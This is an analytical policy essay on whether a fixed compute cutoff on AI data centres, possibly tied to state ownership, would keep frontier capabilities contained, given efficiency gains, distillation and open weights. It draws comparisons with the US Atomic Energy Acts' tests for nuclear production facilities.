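For a regulator, the right baseline is the method developers were using when the cutoff took effect. A cutoff written in 2026 already reflects Transformers and the Chinchilla correction, so they won't reduce the compute requirement again. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research group Forethought, concludes that a hard cap on the size of training runs would hold up better than people had thought. It uses figures from the first version of Gundlach's paper, in which the requirement halved about every 7 months with compute growing as it actually did, but about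 every 13 months at a constant 10^18 FLOP. Almost all of the slower trend came from the single switch to Transformers.

Large sites may also be better placed to discover new methods, because methods that help more at larger scales can show little benefit in small tests. The Chinchilla correction improves efficiency very little at 10^20 FLOP, so a laboratory limited to runs of that size would have had little reason to look for it. This suggests that a developer with a cluster below the cutoff is less likely to discover an advance like the Transformer, though it could still use one that someone else published.

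However, a cutoff might change the direction of research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that past methods may favour large runs because researchers developed them while compute was growing quickly. Under a limit, researchers might look for methods that work well in small runs. A rule that leaves only small clusters in private hands would give every private developer a reason to do this. The historical record would then understate what small clusters can achieve, by an unknown amount.

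### How far to trust the extrapolation

The total of 3,360× is uncertain. An abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, still gives 6,930×, about twice as much. In the paper's sensitivity test, making the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP as measured, gives totals from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain across that range, so that finding is more robust than the total.

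The experiments ran on eight graphics chips over three days, and extrapolating from them to 2023 budgets covers about five orders of magnitude. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho calls this extrapolation heroic and notes that the dependence on scale might itself change at larger scales. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at issue in many proposals, is nearly four orders of magnitude beyond the 2023 budgets. LSTMs are also at a disadvantage in the comparison, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and never did the same for LSTMs.

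*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment in an online discussion of this research, objects that the paper tested six innovations when the field has produced more than 40. Many of the missing ones come from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese developers with much less compute than the leading American companies. One of them, an optimizer called Muon, gives a gain of about 2× by itself. The paper's side replied that the study covers 2012 to mid-2023 and that most of these methods came later. That is a fair defence, but it means a regulator can learn little from the paper about the methods that developers below the cutoff use now.

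Another weakness is that Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from mixture of experts as a constant 2×. Forethought cites one study that found a gain of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and another that found 20× at 10^20. In both studies, the gain grows with compute. If they are right, efficiency gains depend on scale more than the paper claims.

Recent progress is also hard to explain by scale dependence. Models improved a lot in the year before Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter, although training compute grew little. Ho thinks better data explains the improvement more easily.

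### Better data

An experiment published in September 2026 separates the contribution of data from that of model design. It used one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes range from OpenAI's GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open model, and the datasets range from a small collection of web pages linked from Reddit to a heavily filtered scrape of the whole web. The researchers trained small models on all 49 combinations at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, and ran other experiments at budgets from 10^17 to 10^19. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because losses on different datasets aren't comparable.

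At 10^19 FLOP, moving from 2019 to 2025 data gave a 12.0× gain, and moving from the 2019 to the 2025 recipe gave a 3.7× gain. Changing both gave a measured gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. Here too, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains (44×), even though data and recipe looked mostly independent in the test scores.

A cruder comparison points to a similar rate. Nanochat, a small open project, trains a model for about $73 that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train seven years earlier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a guess at the breakdown of this 600-fold saving: 6× from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from using the hardware better, 5× from learning algorithms and 8× from data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, by 40× together, or about 1.7× a year.

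The experimenters doubt that their result applies to frontier models. Much research on model design aims to keep enormous runs stable and fit them into memory. Small runs have neither problem, so the 3.7× figure probably understates how much new designs help large sites. Data filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from both good and poor text. The experiment also left out synthetic data (text written by other models) and material that companies buy from human experts.

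Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested the point about large models in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They made five filtered versions of a sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the text. They trained models of many sizes on each version, often going over the same text repeatedly. The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute, but the best with enough compute and a large enough model.

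Unlike the Transformer, which helps large developers more, a good filter is most useful to developers who lack the compute to train on everything. Mohri and colleagues project that, for a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl, unfiltered text would outperform filtered text at about 10^30 FLOP, which is 2,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Until then, filtering helps all developers, and probably small ones most.

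A developer with 1,000 chips can also download a public dataset and get the full benefit of somebody else's work in choosing which web pages are worth learning from. Gains from private data are harder to copy. According to the comment quoted above, Gopher, a DeepMind model family from 2021, reached the same score on a common-sense test as two public model families from 2023 with about a tenth of the compute. Someone replied that DeepMind had about 20 times as much text from books. If that is the reason, a competitor without the books could not have copied the gain.

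### Why released models catch up so much faster

A gain of 1.57× a year is far below the 16× to 60× in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Wasteful leading models, uncertain compute figures and tuning to the tests explain some of the difference. Real followers can also keep training after pre-training and use stronger models, neither of which the experiments include.

Post-training probably accounts for a good part of the gap. The main recent technique is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Forethought suspects that this favours large models, because a model has to succeed sometimes before there is anything to strengthen, and small models stop improving earlier. No one has measured how the effect varies with compute. If Forethought is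 right, a small developer would have trouble producing these abilities from scratch and would have a strong reason to copy them.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up with them. Such a laboratory seems unlikely to out-invent the leaders. A shortage of compute pushes researchers to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it, but AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and the leaders can run more of them. Google and OpenAI, which both have plenty of chips, developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

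Copying published methods works better. DeepMind revealed only the broad design of AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting protein structures, before it published the full paper. A small academic team still built a rival within seven months. By Epoch AI's estimates, the rival used about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, against 3 × 10^21 for AlphaFold 2, though it scored 80% on the main accuracy measure against AlphaFold's 90%. Openness lowers the compute needed for an old capability, but it doesn't favour small developers by much, because leaders read their rivals' papers too.

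Distillation favours followers, since the leader has no stronger model to learn from. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT with 3% of the training compute. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that distillation beats ordinary training only if both the compute or data for distillation stays below a limit that depends on the size of the student (the model that learns) and the teacher already exists or has some other use. A developer below the cutoff who can query a frontier model may well meet both conditions.

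Epoch AI estimates that distillation can cut the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The savings can be far larger for narrow abilities. The evidence is thin, and some of it concerns data or model size rather than compute. Distilled models also tend to do worse on tasks that require broad factual knowledge.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

In the best-documented case, OpenAI released o1, the first major reasoning model, in 2024, and DeepSeek followed in early 2025 with R1, which came close to o1 on at least some tests. Epoch AI estimates that R1's training took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and makes a speculative guess of 4 × 10^25 for o1. On those figures, a cluster of 10,000 H100s at 40% use would take about 12 days to train R1 and about four months to train o1.

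Nobody can say how much of that tenfold saving came from DeepSeek's own ideas. It invented methods that others have since adopted, but it also knew from o1 that long chains of reasoning worked. The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI give much of the credit to distillation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they accuse DeepSeek and five other Chinese developers of training on the outputs of American models on a huge scale, and call this the core of the developers' strategy. They add that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of the data it obtained this way. A compute estimate for R1 similarly leaves out the compute that went into the teacher models.

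DeepSeek then had R1 write about 800,000 worked examples, around 4 billion tokens, and trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on them. The table gives the scores Epoch AI reports on a mathematics contest (AIME), a set of competition problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The last column estimates the training compute for one pass through the examples, using the usual formula of 6 × parameters × tokens.

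| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA | Compute for one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | – |
| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP |

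One training pass for the largest student model takes about one five-thousandth of R1's training compute, and less than a hundredth of the lowest training-compute threshold in Executive Order 14110. A cluster of 1,000 H100s at 40% utilization could finish a pass in about half an hour, and several passes in a working day. No cutoff on facility size could cover a job this small.

The figure is so small because it leaves out the training Alibaba had already done. Qwen2.5-72B took 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the 32-billion-parameter version took about 3.8 × 10^24 if Alibaba trained it on the same data. That is nearly as much as R1, so the student model saved almost no compute once this earlier training is included. Its developer could skip that training because Alibaba had published the model's weights, the trained parameters that anyone with suitable hardware can run or train further.

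The table also shows that smaller students lose more performance, and that the loss is much greater on the contest and science questions than on MATH. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities.

More recent models show a similar catch-up on a broader measure. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, GPT-5, trained with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, scored 150.0 in August 2025. Less than six months later, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 after training with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The scores are within each other's margins of error, and Kimi K2.5 used about one-eleventh of the compute, although GPT-5's compute estimate is speculative. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete the Kimi K2.5 training run in 17 days at 40% utilization.

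### Whether holding the sites holds the capability

One reading of this evidence supports a cutoff. New abilities have mostly appeared first at the companies with the most compute, and the most important design changes yield their gains at large scale. Developers with less compute then depend on a stronger model to learn from or on weights that others have trained. If the state owned or licensed the largest sites, it would control where new capabilities first appear, and private developers with smaller clusters could only reproduce them later.

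The other reading is that control of the starting place doesn't last. Datasets, published methods and model weights can be copied, and a chatbot's answers can be turned into a dataset. Once the owner of a large site publishes a model's weights, the operator of a cluster below the cutoff doesn't need to repeat the training run. From January to about May 2026, the best models with published weights were on average four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index.

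Each reading is right about a different stage. The largest sites largely determine when an ability first exists, and what their owners release strongly affects how soon others have it. A state that owned the sites but sold access to the models much as companies do now would still be giving everyone else models to distill. Restricting who can buy access only partly prevents this. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges that it attributes to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The exchanges went through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in violation of Anthropic's regional restrictions.

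The state could restrict its strongest models to its own use or to a few trusted customers, as Epoch AI suggests leading companies might. That would give up much of the sites' economic value, and it wouldn't recall weights that are already public or stop a foreign developer from publishing new ones. It would slow followers down, though, and it would make control of model weights at least as important as control of buildings. Without new teacher models, private developers would have to rely on public data, published methods and their own research. Their yearly gain might then be closer to the 1.57× in the small experiments than to the 16× or more among released models, but no one has measured it at or near frontier scale.

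## How long would a fixed cutoff hold?

If training efficiency improves 10× a year, which is Ho's best guess, a fixed cutoff holds for about one year for each factor of ten between the compute first used to reach a capability and the most compute a cluster below the cutoff can provide. Chips also improve and sites grow, so each year the cutoff covers more facilities that are far from the frontier.

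### From a margin to a number of years

Suppose a capability first took C FLOP of training compute, and the amount needed falls by a factor of g each year. After t years a developer needs C/g^t. If a below-cutoff cluster can spend at most T, it can match the capability once C/g^t has fallen to T. Solving for t gives:

t = ln(C/T) / ln(g)

T, the most compute a developer can use in a training run under the cutoff, depends on the cutoff, the share of the cluster's capacity the developer uses and the length of the run. A cluster just under 10^20 FLOP/s, running at 40% of capacity, can perform about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

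| Yearly factor g | What g measures | Years if C/T = 10 | Years if C/T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | Public data and model recipes in small runs, 2019–2025 | 5.1 | 10.2 |
| 3 | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 10 | Ho's judgement from the published evidence | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 16 | Scher's median across capability levels, 2023–2025 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 60 | Scher's weighted mean across the same levels | 0.6 | 1.1 |

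A much stricter cutoff adds little time, because the time it holds grows only with the logarithm of the safety margin. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The cluster in the example could do that much computation today in a 145-day run, so a cutoff at 10^20 FLOP/s offers almost no protection at that scale. To limit exempt clusters to a tenth of Grok 4's compute in a 100-day run, the state would have to cover every cluster above about 15,000 H100s. Limiting them to a hundredth would lower the cutoff to about 1,500 H100s, equivalent to five racks of Nvidia's newest chips, and would add only one more year if training efficiency improved 10× a year.

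The developer still has to carry out the run after the wait. It can start sooner if it accepts a longer run with less efficient methods. Waiting time plus running time is shortest when the run lasts 1/ln(g) years, which is about 11 months if efficiency grows 3× a year, five months at 10× and three months at 60×. A legal limit on run length slows such a developer only if it is shorter than that.

These waits assume a cutoff written in FLOP/s. If the cutoff is a number of chips instead, T grows as chips improve, and the denominator becomes ln(g × h), where h is the yearly growth in performance per chip. With h at 1.6, the recent rate in leading clusters, the wait falls from five years to two and a half at g = 1.57, and from one year to ten months at g = 10.

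### Why no rate in the table fits a future model

The choice of rate changes the answer from years to months, and each figure describes a situation that a regulator may not face.

The 1.57× figure comes from runs more than 10 million times smaller than Grok 4's. The 3× figure includes the one-time gain from switching to Transformers. Scher's two figures come from models already on sale, which followers could copy, so they would be too high for a model kept secret. Ho's 10× is a judgement based on these different kinds of evidence, so it doesn't correspond to any single situation.

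A harder problem is that nobody knows C in advance, because a state has to choose its cutoff before anyone has trained the model it worries about. For some abilities, C may already be smaller than T, in which case the cutoff never held. Pilz, Heim and Brown cite AlphaFold, a protein-structure system whose first version took only about 10^20 FLOP to train. They think similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon, though they expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general-purpose models.

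The computing power used to run a model makes C even less certain. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model trained below a compute threshold might match one above it if its user lets it work much longer on each problem. In one of the paper's examples, performance kept improving as the compute used to run the model rose 10,000-fold. But such gains require research, and a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual compute might waste most of it. Barnett adds that running models at a dangerous scale may need a large cluster anyway. In that case, a cutoff on facilities works better than one on training compute because it covers the cluster whether the owner is training or running a model.

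### The same number catches more sites every year

A fixed cutoff in FLOP/s also becomes too broad. The table shows how many Nvidia chips it takes to reach 10^20 FLOP/s, the cluster cutoff in Executive Order 14110. The A100's speed is from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), and the others are from Nvidia's specifications, without the speed-up for skipping zeros.

| Chip, oldest first | 16-bit operations per second | Chips needed, 16-bit | Chips needed, 8-bit |
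|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.31 × 10^15 | 321,000 | – |
| H100 | 0.99 × 10^15 | 101,000 | 51,000 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 2.5 × 10^15 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Rubin | 4.0 × 10^15 | 25,000 | 5,700 |

The number format matters more for the newest chips, since switching from 16-bit to 8-bit doubles an H100's speed but more than quadruples a Rubin chip's. A law that didn't specify the format would cover a cluster of 6,000 Rubin chips if speed were measured in 8-bit, but exempt a cluster of 24,000 if it were measured in 16-bit.

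By NVIDIA's figures, a 100-megawatt data center holds 40,000 Rubin chips, which together perform 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, above the order's cutoff. A planned Japanese national facility for AI in robots and other machines, with 27,500 of the chips, would also exceed it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the order's second condition as networking above 100 gigabits per second. That condition no longer limits which facilities are covered, since a single Rubin chip's network link is more than ten times as fast.

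The sites have grown even faster than the chips. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3× a year. When it varied the data to reflect errors in its estimates, the rate ranged from 2.3× to 5.1× a year. At 3.3× a year, a cutoff set at the size of the largest site would equal a tenth of the record in just under two years.

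That is close to what happened. Colossus was the largest site in September 2024, with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. Its successor, Colossus 2, was the largest in late November 2026, with the equivalent of 1,475,000, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2 draws 1,246 megawatts, more than the 1,037-megawatt Amazon site that held the power record earlier that month.

A cutoff at 100,000 H100-equivalents would have covered one site in Epoch AI's data in September 2024. By June 11, 2026 it would have covered 25, belonging to about ten owners. Google had seven of them, and all but two were in the United States. Projects already in the data would bring the total to about 40 by the start of 2028. The true numbers are higher, because the data then included only about 26% of the world's AI computing capacity, though Epoch AI had looked hardest for the largest sites.

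These figures use 8-bit speeds, which overstate the newest chips' advantage. Some of the 25 sites may also never train a notable model, so a rule aimed at training would cover even more sites that it shouldn't.

The computing capacity of the largest site won't always grow smoothly. Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Two sites of around 3.5 million H100-equivalents should then bring the largest site's capacity back to its trend, if they open on schedule.

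A cutoff in megawatts becomes too broad more slowly, because the power record doubles every ten months instead of every seven, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But power is a poor measure of computing capacity when sites use different chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data center in Inner Mongolia with 170 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. A 100-megawatt site full of Rubin chips would have more than four times Horinger's 8-bit capacity, yet a 150-megawatt cutoff would cover only Horinger.

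The cost of building a cluster that reaches a fixed cutoff also falls. Epoch AI estimates that since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. If that continues and other equipment gets cheaper at the same pace, a cluster that costs $3.5 billion today will cost under $500 million in five years.

Laws that count training compute have the same problem. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 will exceed 10^26. The number of models added each year also grows, so a regulator with a fixed staff would fall further behind each year.

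### Why the largest sites can stay ahead while others catch up

Two effects can make a fixed cutoff too broad and too narrow at the same time. The access effect lowers the price of an existing capability, and the performance effect lets a fixed budget buy more performance. Pilz, Heim and Brown derive both from a model they adapted from Tucker and colleagues' work on data efficiency. In the model, a developer spends i dollars. Hardware determines how many operations the money buys, b = f_h(i), and algorithms determine how much performance those operations produce, p = f_a(b). Performance is therefore p = f_a(f_h(i)), and both functions improve over time.

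Their main example follows three kinds of developer towards an ability called Capability X. Suppose, for illustration, that X would cost $10 billion at the start, hardware and algorithms together improve efficiency tenfold a year, and the three developers can spend $1 billion, $100 million and $1 million.

- At the start, nobody can train a model with X.
- After one year X costs $1 billion, and the largest developer gets it first.
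- After two years the middle developer has it too.
- After four years the smallest developer can afford it. By then the largest developer's $1 billion buys what would have cost $10 trillion at the start.

The largest developer always keeps the lead, but X still spreads to everyone. A cutoff between the first and second developers keeps X inside covered sites for only one year, though it keeps whichever model is strongest at the time inside them for as long as the pattern lasts.

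The pattern can end if better performance stops being useful beyond some point. Pilz, Heim and Brown give the example of reading handwritten digits, which programs have done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and where further progress hardly matters. Once leaders reach such a ceiling, followers catch up completely. For a weapon, the ceiling may be a working recipe, after which a stronger model is of little use to the leader unless it helps with defence.

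The example makes three simplifications that the paper later drops: spending stays constant, everyone gets the same efficiency gains, and developers can use only models they trained themselves. The first two understate the leaders' advantage, because leaders have raised their spending much faster than others and increasingly keep their methods secret. OpenAI, for example, described GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but said almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. The third understates what followers can do, since they can pay to use a leader's model, download one that has been released, or steal one.

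Rising spending can also make a fixed cutoff last longer for newer capabilities. If the largest training runs grow as fast as the largest sites, a capability that first appears a year later starts with a C/T that is 3.3 times higher. The cutoff then holds about six months longer for it at g = 10, and 13 months longer at g = 3. The same growth makes the cutoff cover too many sites, but a state could reasonably accept some over-inclusion in return for the extra time if covering an extra site costs little.

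### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Recent AI releases support the model's prediction about who comes first, but followers have caught up faster than its simple version implies. Kimi K2.5, for instance, matched GPT-5 in less than six months with about one-eleventh of the compute. At g = 10, the formula predicts a delay of almost 13 months for that ratio. The actual delay implies a g of more than 120, which is higher than every rate in the table.

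One pair of models can't establish a rate, especially a pair that stands out because its scores are so close, and GPT-5's compute is a speculative estimate. But the main problem is probably the third simplification, that followers must repeat the leader's work. Moonshot could start from published methods and, if Anthropic is right, from Claude's answers.

The gap in facilities is much wider than the gap in models. In early November 2026, Huawei's Horinger site had 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, according to Epoch AI. Yet early that year the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trailed the best closed models by only about four months. The two gaps aren't strictly comparable, since a developer can rent chips in several places and a large site spends much of its time serving users. Even so, a state that owned every site larger than Horinger shouldn't assume that a tenfold lead in hardware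 would put it years ahead in capability.

A few months may still be useful if the leader spots a dangerous ability at once and warns the government. Pilz, Heim and Brown caution that developers may miss such abilities in testing, and that some may be discovered only after many people have access. Any delay in noticing an ability uses up part of those few months.

### Whether the number only has to pick out cases

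Critics of compute thresholds see this as a reason to stop using them. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, questioned in 2024 whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that such thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Dean Ball made a related argument the same year in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*.

Ball argues that because compute is a cost, AI developers want to use less of it for the same result, and a legal threshold gives them another reason to. He cites a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with roughly one-eighteenth as many parameters. US banking law also treats banks differently according to their size, but that works tolerably well because banks generally want to grow.

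Ball objects both to raising the cutoff over time and to leaving it fixed. If the government keeps raising it to follow the frontier, it regulates only a few large companies that already test their models, while smaller ones soon reach the same abilities with less compute. If it leaves the cutoff alone, it ends up supervising much of the industry. Ball would keep reporting requirements for the largest training runs but otherwise rely on existing law and on technical standards for testing.

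The point about incentives is weaker for a cutoff on facilities. A company wants to spend less compute on each model, but it also wants more chips so that it can train more models and serve more users. In that respect, capacity is more like a bank's assets. But a company can avoid the cutoff by building several sites just below it and networking them together. Epoch AI says this is uncommon today, though developers have shown that it works at smaller scales.

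Heim and Koessler respond to critics by defending a narrower use of compute thresholds. They accept that training compute is a crude proxy for risk and that efficiency gains weaken it, but a regulator can calculate it before training begins, unlike test results. They would use the threshold as an "initial filter". Developers above it would have to notify the government and test their models, and their further obligations would depend partly on the results. They think Hooker's paper raises some real difficulties but overlooks this use and misdescribes the laws that already include thresholds.

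*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that without a compute threshold, a government concerned about dangerous abilities would have to require expensive tests of every new model, which many start-ups couldn't afford. With a threshold, it could instead test every model trained with more compute than GPT-4, for example, and raise the threshold if the tests found nothing dangerous.

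Treating the cutoff as a first filter answers the complaint about over-inclusion well, because if a harmless model exceeds the cutoff, the developer loses only some time and money on tests. It answers the complaint about efficiency much less well, because regulators don't examine models that fall below the cutoff. Heim and Koessler call the efficiency gains gradual, which is fair at 3× a year. At 10× a year, efficiency would improve a hundredfold between reviews held every two years. They also recommend counting only pre-training compute, although they cite estimates that post-training can add as much capability as 5 to 20 times more compute would.

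Heim and Koessler recommend updating the cutoff and list reasons to raise or lower it. Transformer doesn't address updates because it is about how to notice a dangerous ability when it first emerges. A fixed cutoff can serve that purpose for some time, since new abilities tend to appear first at the largest scale, but a government can't use it to locate the same ability two years later.

Neither side thinks that a count of operations shows whether a model is dangerous, and Ball would still have the largest developers report to the government. They disagree mainly about how much should follow from crossing the cutoff.

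### When crossing the line means state ownership

A cutoff can be defended as a filter only if a second stage follows it. Under a licensing law, that stage could be an inspection or a set of tests, after which the regulator might impose almost nothing. A rule that the state must own every site above 10^20 FLOP/s has no such stage, so the cutoff alone determines the outcome. Heim and Koessler reject using a cutoff this way, as does Transformer, even for consequences milder than ownership.

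The consequences of a mistake also depend on how the cutoff is used. As a filter, a US cutoff fixed at 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 would have led the government to ask questions about 23 sites by June 2026. As an ownership rule, it would have required the government to take over those sites, including some that mostly serve customers, and would still have left private developers free to train on any cluster below the cutoff.

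Heim and Koessler allow a regulator to impose precautions based on the cutoff alone, provided it can lift them if they prove unnecessary. A reporting duty is easy to lift. Ownership is much harder to reverse, because by the time the state decides that it didn't need a site, the staff and customers may have gone elsewhere and the chips will be out of date.

Their defence could survive in a weaker form, where the state uses the cutoff to choose which sites to examine and decides whether to take them based on some other finding. The cutoff would then function as a licensing rule, and the case for ownership would depend on the other finding.

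A state might also want large computing sites for reasons unrelated to dangerous models, such as their profits or their demands on the power grid. In that case size is what matters, even if a smaller cluster can train an equally good model. But if a government justifies ownership by the danger of what the sites can train, its cutoff needs to track that danger. At current rates of improvement in training efficiency, a fixed cutoff may stop doing so before the government has finished buying the first site.

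## How did earlier laws draw such lines while the technology improved?

In 1946 the US Congress had to decide which nuclear plants the government would own. It based the rule on what a plant could produce, without setting a numerical threshold. In the 1990s US presidents had to decide which computers companies could sell abroad without a licence. They used a numerical threshold and had to change it repeatedly.

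### A test of potential output

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the US Congress made a new agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, the exclusive owner of all facilities for producing fissionable material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. A facility could stay in other hands only if it met two conditions:

- It was useful for research and development.
- In the Commission's opinion, its "potential production rate" was too low to make enough material for an atomic weapon "within a reasonable period of time".

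The second condition works like the arithmetic for a training run, with the plant's production rate in place of cluster capacity. The rate multiplied by time gives an amount of material, which the Commission had to compare with the amount needed for a weapon.

The Act gave no figure for the rate, the period or the amount, so the Commission could revise any of them without asking Congress for a new law. Suppose it had decided that a reasonable period was one year and that a bomb needed 6 kg of plutonium, roughly the amount in the Nagasaki bomb. If it then learned that 3 kg was enough, a research reactor able to make 4 kg a year would lose its exemption, regardless of the size of the building or the owner's plans.

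A test like this can stay current if the agency applying it keeps up with the technology. But the owner of a laboratory couldn't tell from the text whether the laboratory was exempt.

The exemption was also narrower than the one in most AI proposals. The state owned every commercial plant, however little it produced. Congress made state ownership the default and exempted only weak research facilities, while a cluster-size cutoff leaves sites in private hands unless they are large. If the Commission misjudged what a weapon required, the mistake affected only some laboratories, but the same mistake in a cluster-size cutoff would affect every private developer below it.

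Congress supplemented the facility test with other controls. The Commission owned all fissionable material in the country and could distribute it only in amounts too small for a bomb. Except for research, anyone who wanted to make or acquire production equipment needed a licence. A laboratory that wrongly kept its exemption still did not own the plutonium it made. A law that controlled only the size of AI clusters would lack such additional controls.

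### From ownership to licensing

Congress kept the test in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* but also exempted facilities licensed by the Commission from state ownership, so companies could now own commercial plants. Once the Commission had found in writing that a type of facility was of practical value to industry, it could license such facilities for up to 40 years at a time. It could not license foreign-controlled companies or anyone whose licence it thought would harm national defence or public safety. Research facilities had their own licence, with as little regulation as the Commission thought safe.

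The 1954 Act defined a production facility as equipment that the Commission had determined "by rule" could produce special nuclear material, the new term for fissionable material, in a quantity "of significance to the common defense and security". The definition also covered equipment that could produce it in a way that affected public health and safety, and important parts specially designed for either kind of equipment. Congress again set no numerical threshold. But a rule applies to a whole class of equipment, so an owner could find out whether its equipment was covered more easily than under a test that depended on the Commission's opinion of each plant.

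The state gave up its monopoly on plants but kept title to all special nuclear material, including what private plants produced, and paid those producers a fair price for it.

The 1946 test remains almost word for word in the *Production facilities* section of the current U.S. Code. It has mattered less since 1954, because private owners have needed only a licence to keep a plant.

### Smaller plants and smaller bombs

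Nuclear technology improved in ways that would have made a rule based on size ineffective. Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope U-235, and a bomb needs a much higher share. Gaseous diffusion, the older method, raises the share by pushing uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. Gas centrifuges instead spin the gas at high speed.

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran 2005) quotes an estimate by the nuclear specialist Marvin Miller for a centrifuge plant that could make 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year. It would probably need less than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 80 households use, and 500 square metres, slightly more than a basketball court. A diffusion plant with the same output needs far more space and power, so it is much easier to find. The diffusion plant also takes months to reach full production after it starts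 up or changes its product, while a centrifuge plant takes hours.

The 1946 wording refers to output, so it covers centrifuge plants as well as diffusion plants. If Congress had drawn its line in floor area or megawatts, centrifuges would have made it useless. But the state still has to find the plant, and centrifuges run under vacuum, so a leak mostly draws air in and releases little uranium for inspectors to detect. Miller also noted that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had no way to verify how much enrichment a centrifuge plant could do, so an operator could understate it. An AI regulator would have similar trouble with a cluster whose owner keeps its training methods secret.

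A secret enrichment plant can be even smaller if it starts with low-enriched reactor fuel, because another plant has already done much of the enrichment. Similarly, DeepSeek's student models needed little compute because they learned from a model that had already been trained.

A bomb also turned out to need less material than the official figure. The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which it can't rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. The values, which an expert group recommended in 1977, are 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium. In *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed for Pure Fission Nuclear Weapons*, Cochran and Paine (1995) of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that these were about eight times too high and proposed 1 kg and 3 kg.

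Their evidence was mostly historical. The Nagasaki bomb yielded 20 kilotons from 6.1 kg of plutonium, and they calculated that the same design would have yielded one kiloton from 3 kg. In 1951 the United States tested one bomb with 1 to 2 kg of plutonium and another with 5 to 6 kg of highly enriched uranium, and each yielded about a kiloton. American regulators already applied their strictest security rules to 2 kg of plutonium.

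Cochran and Paine used a simplified model of a fuel factory to show how the choice between an 8 kg and a 1 kg threshold affects inspections. Each year about 15 kg of plutonium gets stuck in the factory's equipment, where the operator can measure it only to within 10%. The uncertainty grows by 1.5 kg a year, so it reaches 8 kg in about five years but 1 kg in less than one. With the lower threshold, inspectors would have to demand a shutdown and a clean-out within the first year.

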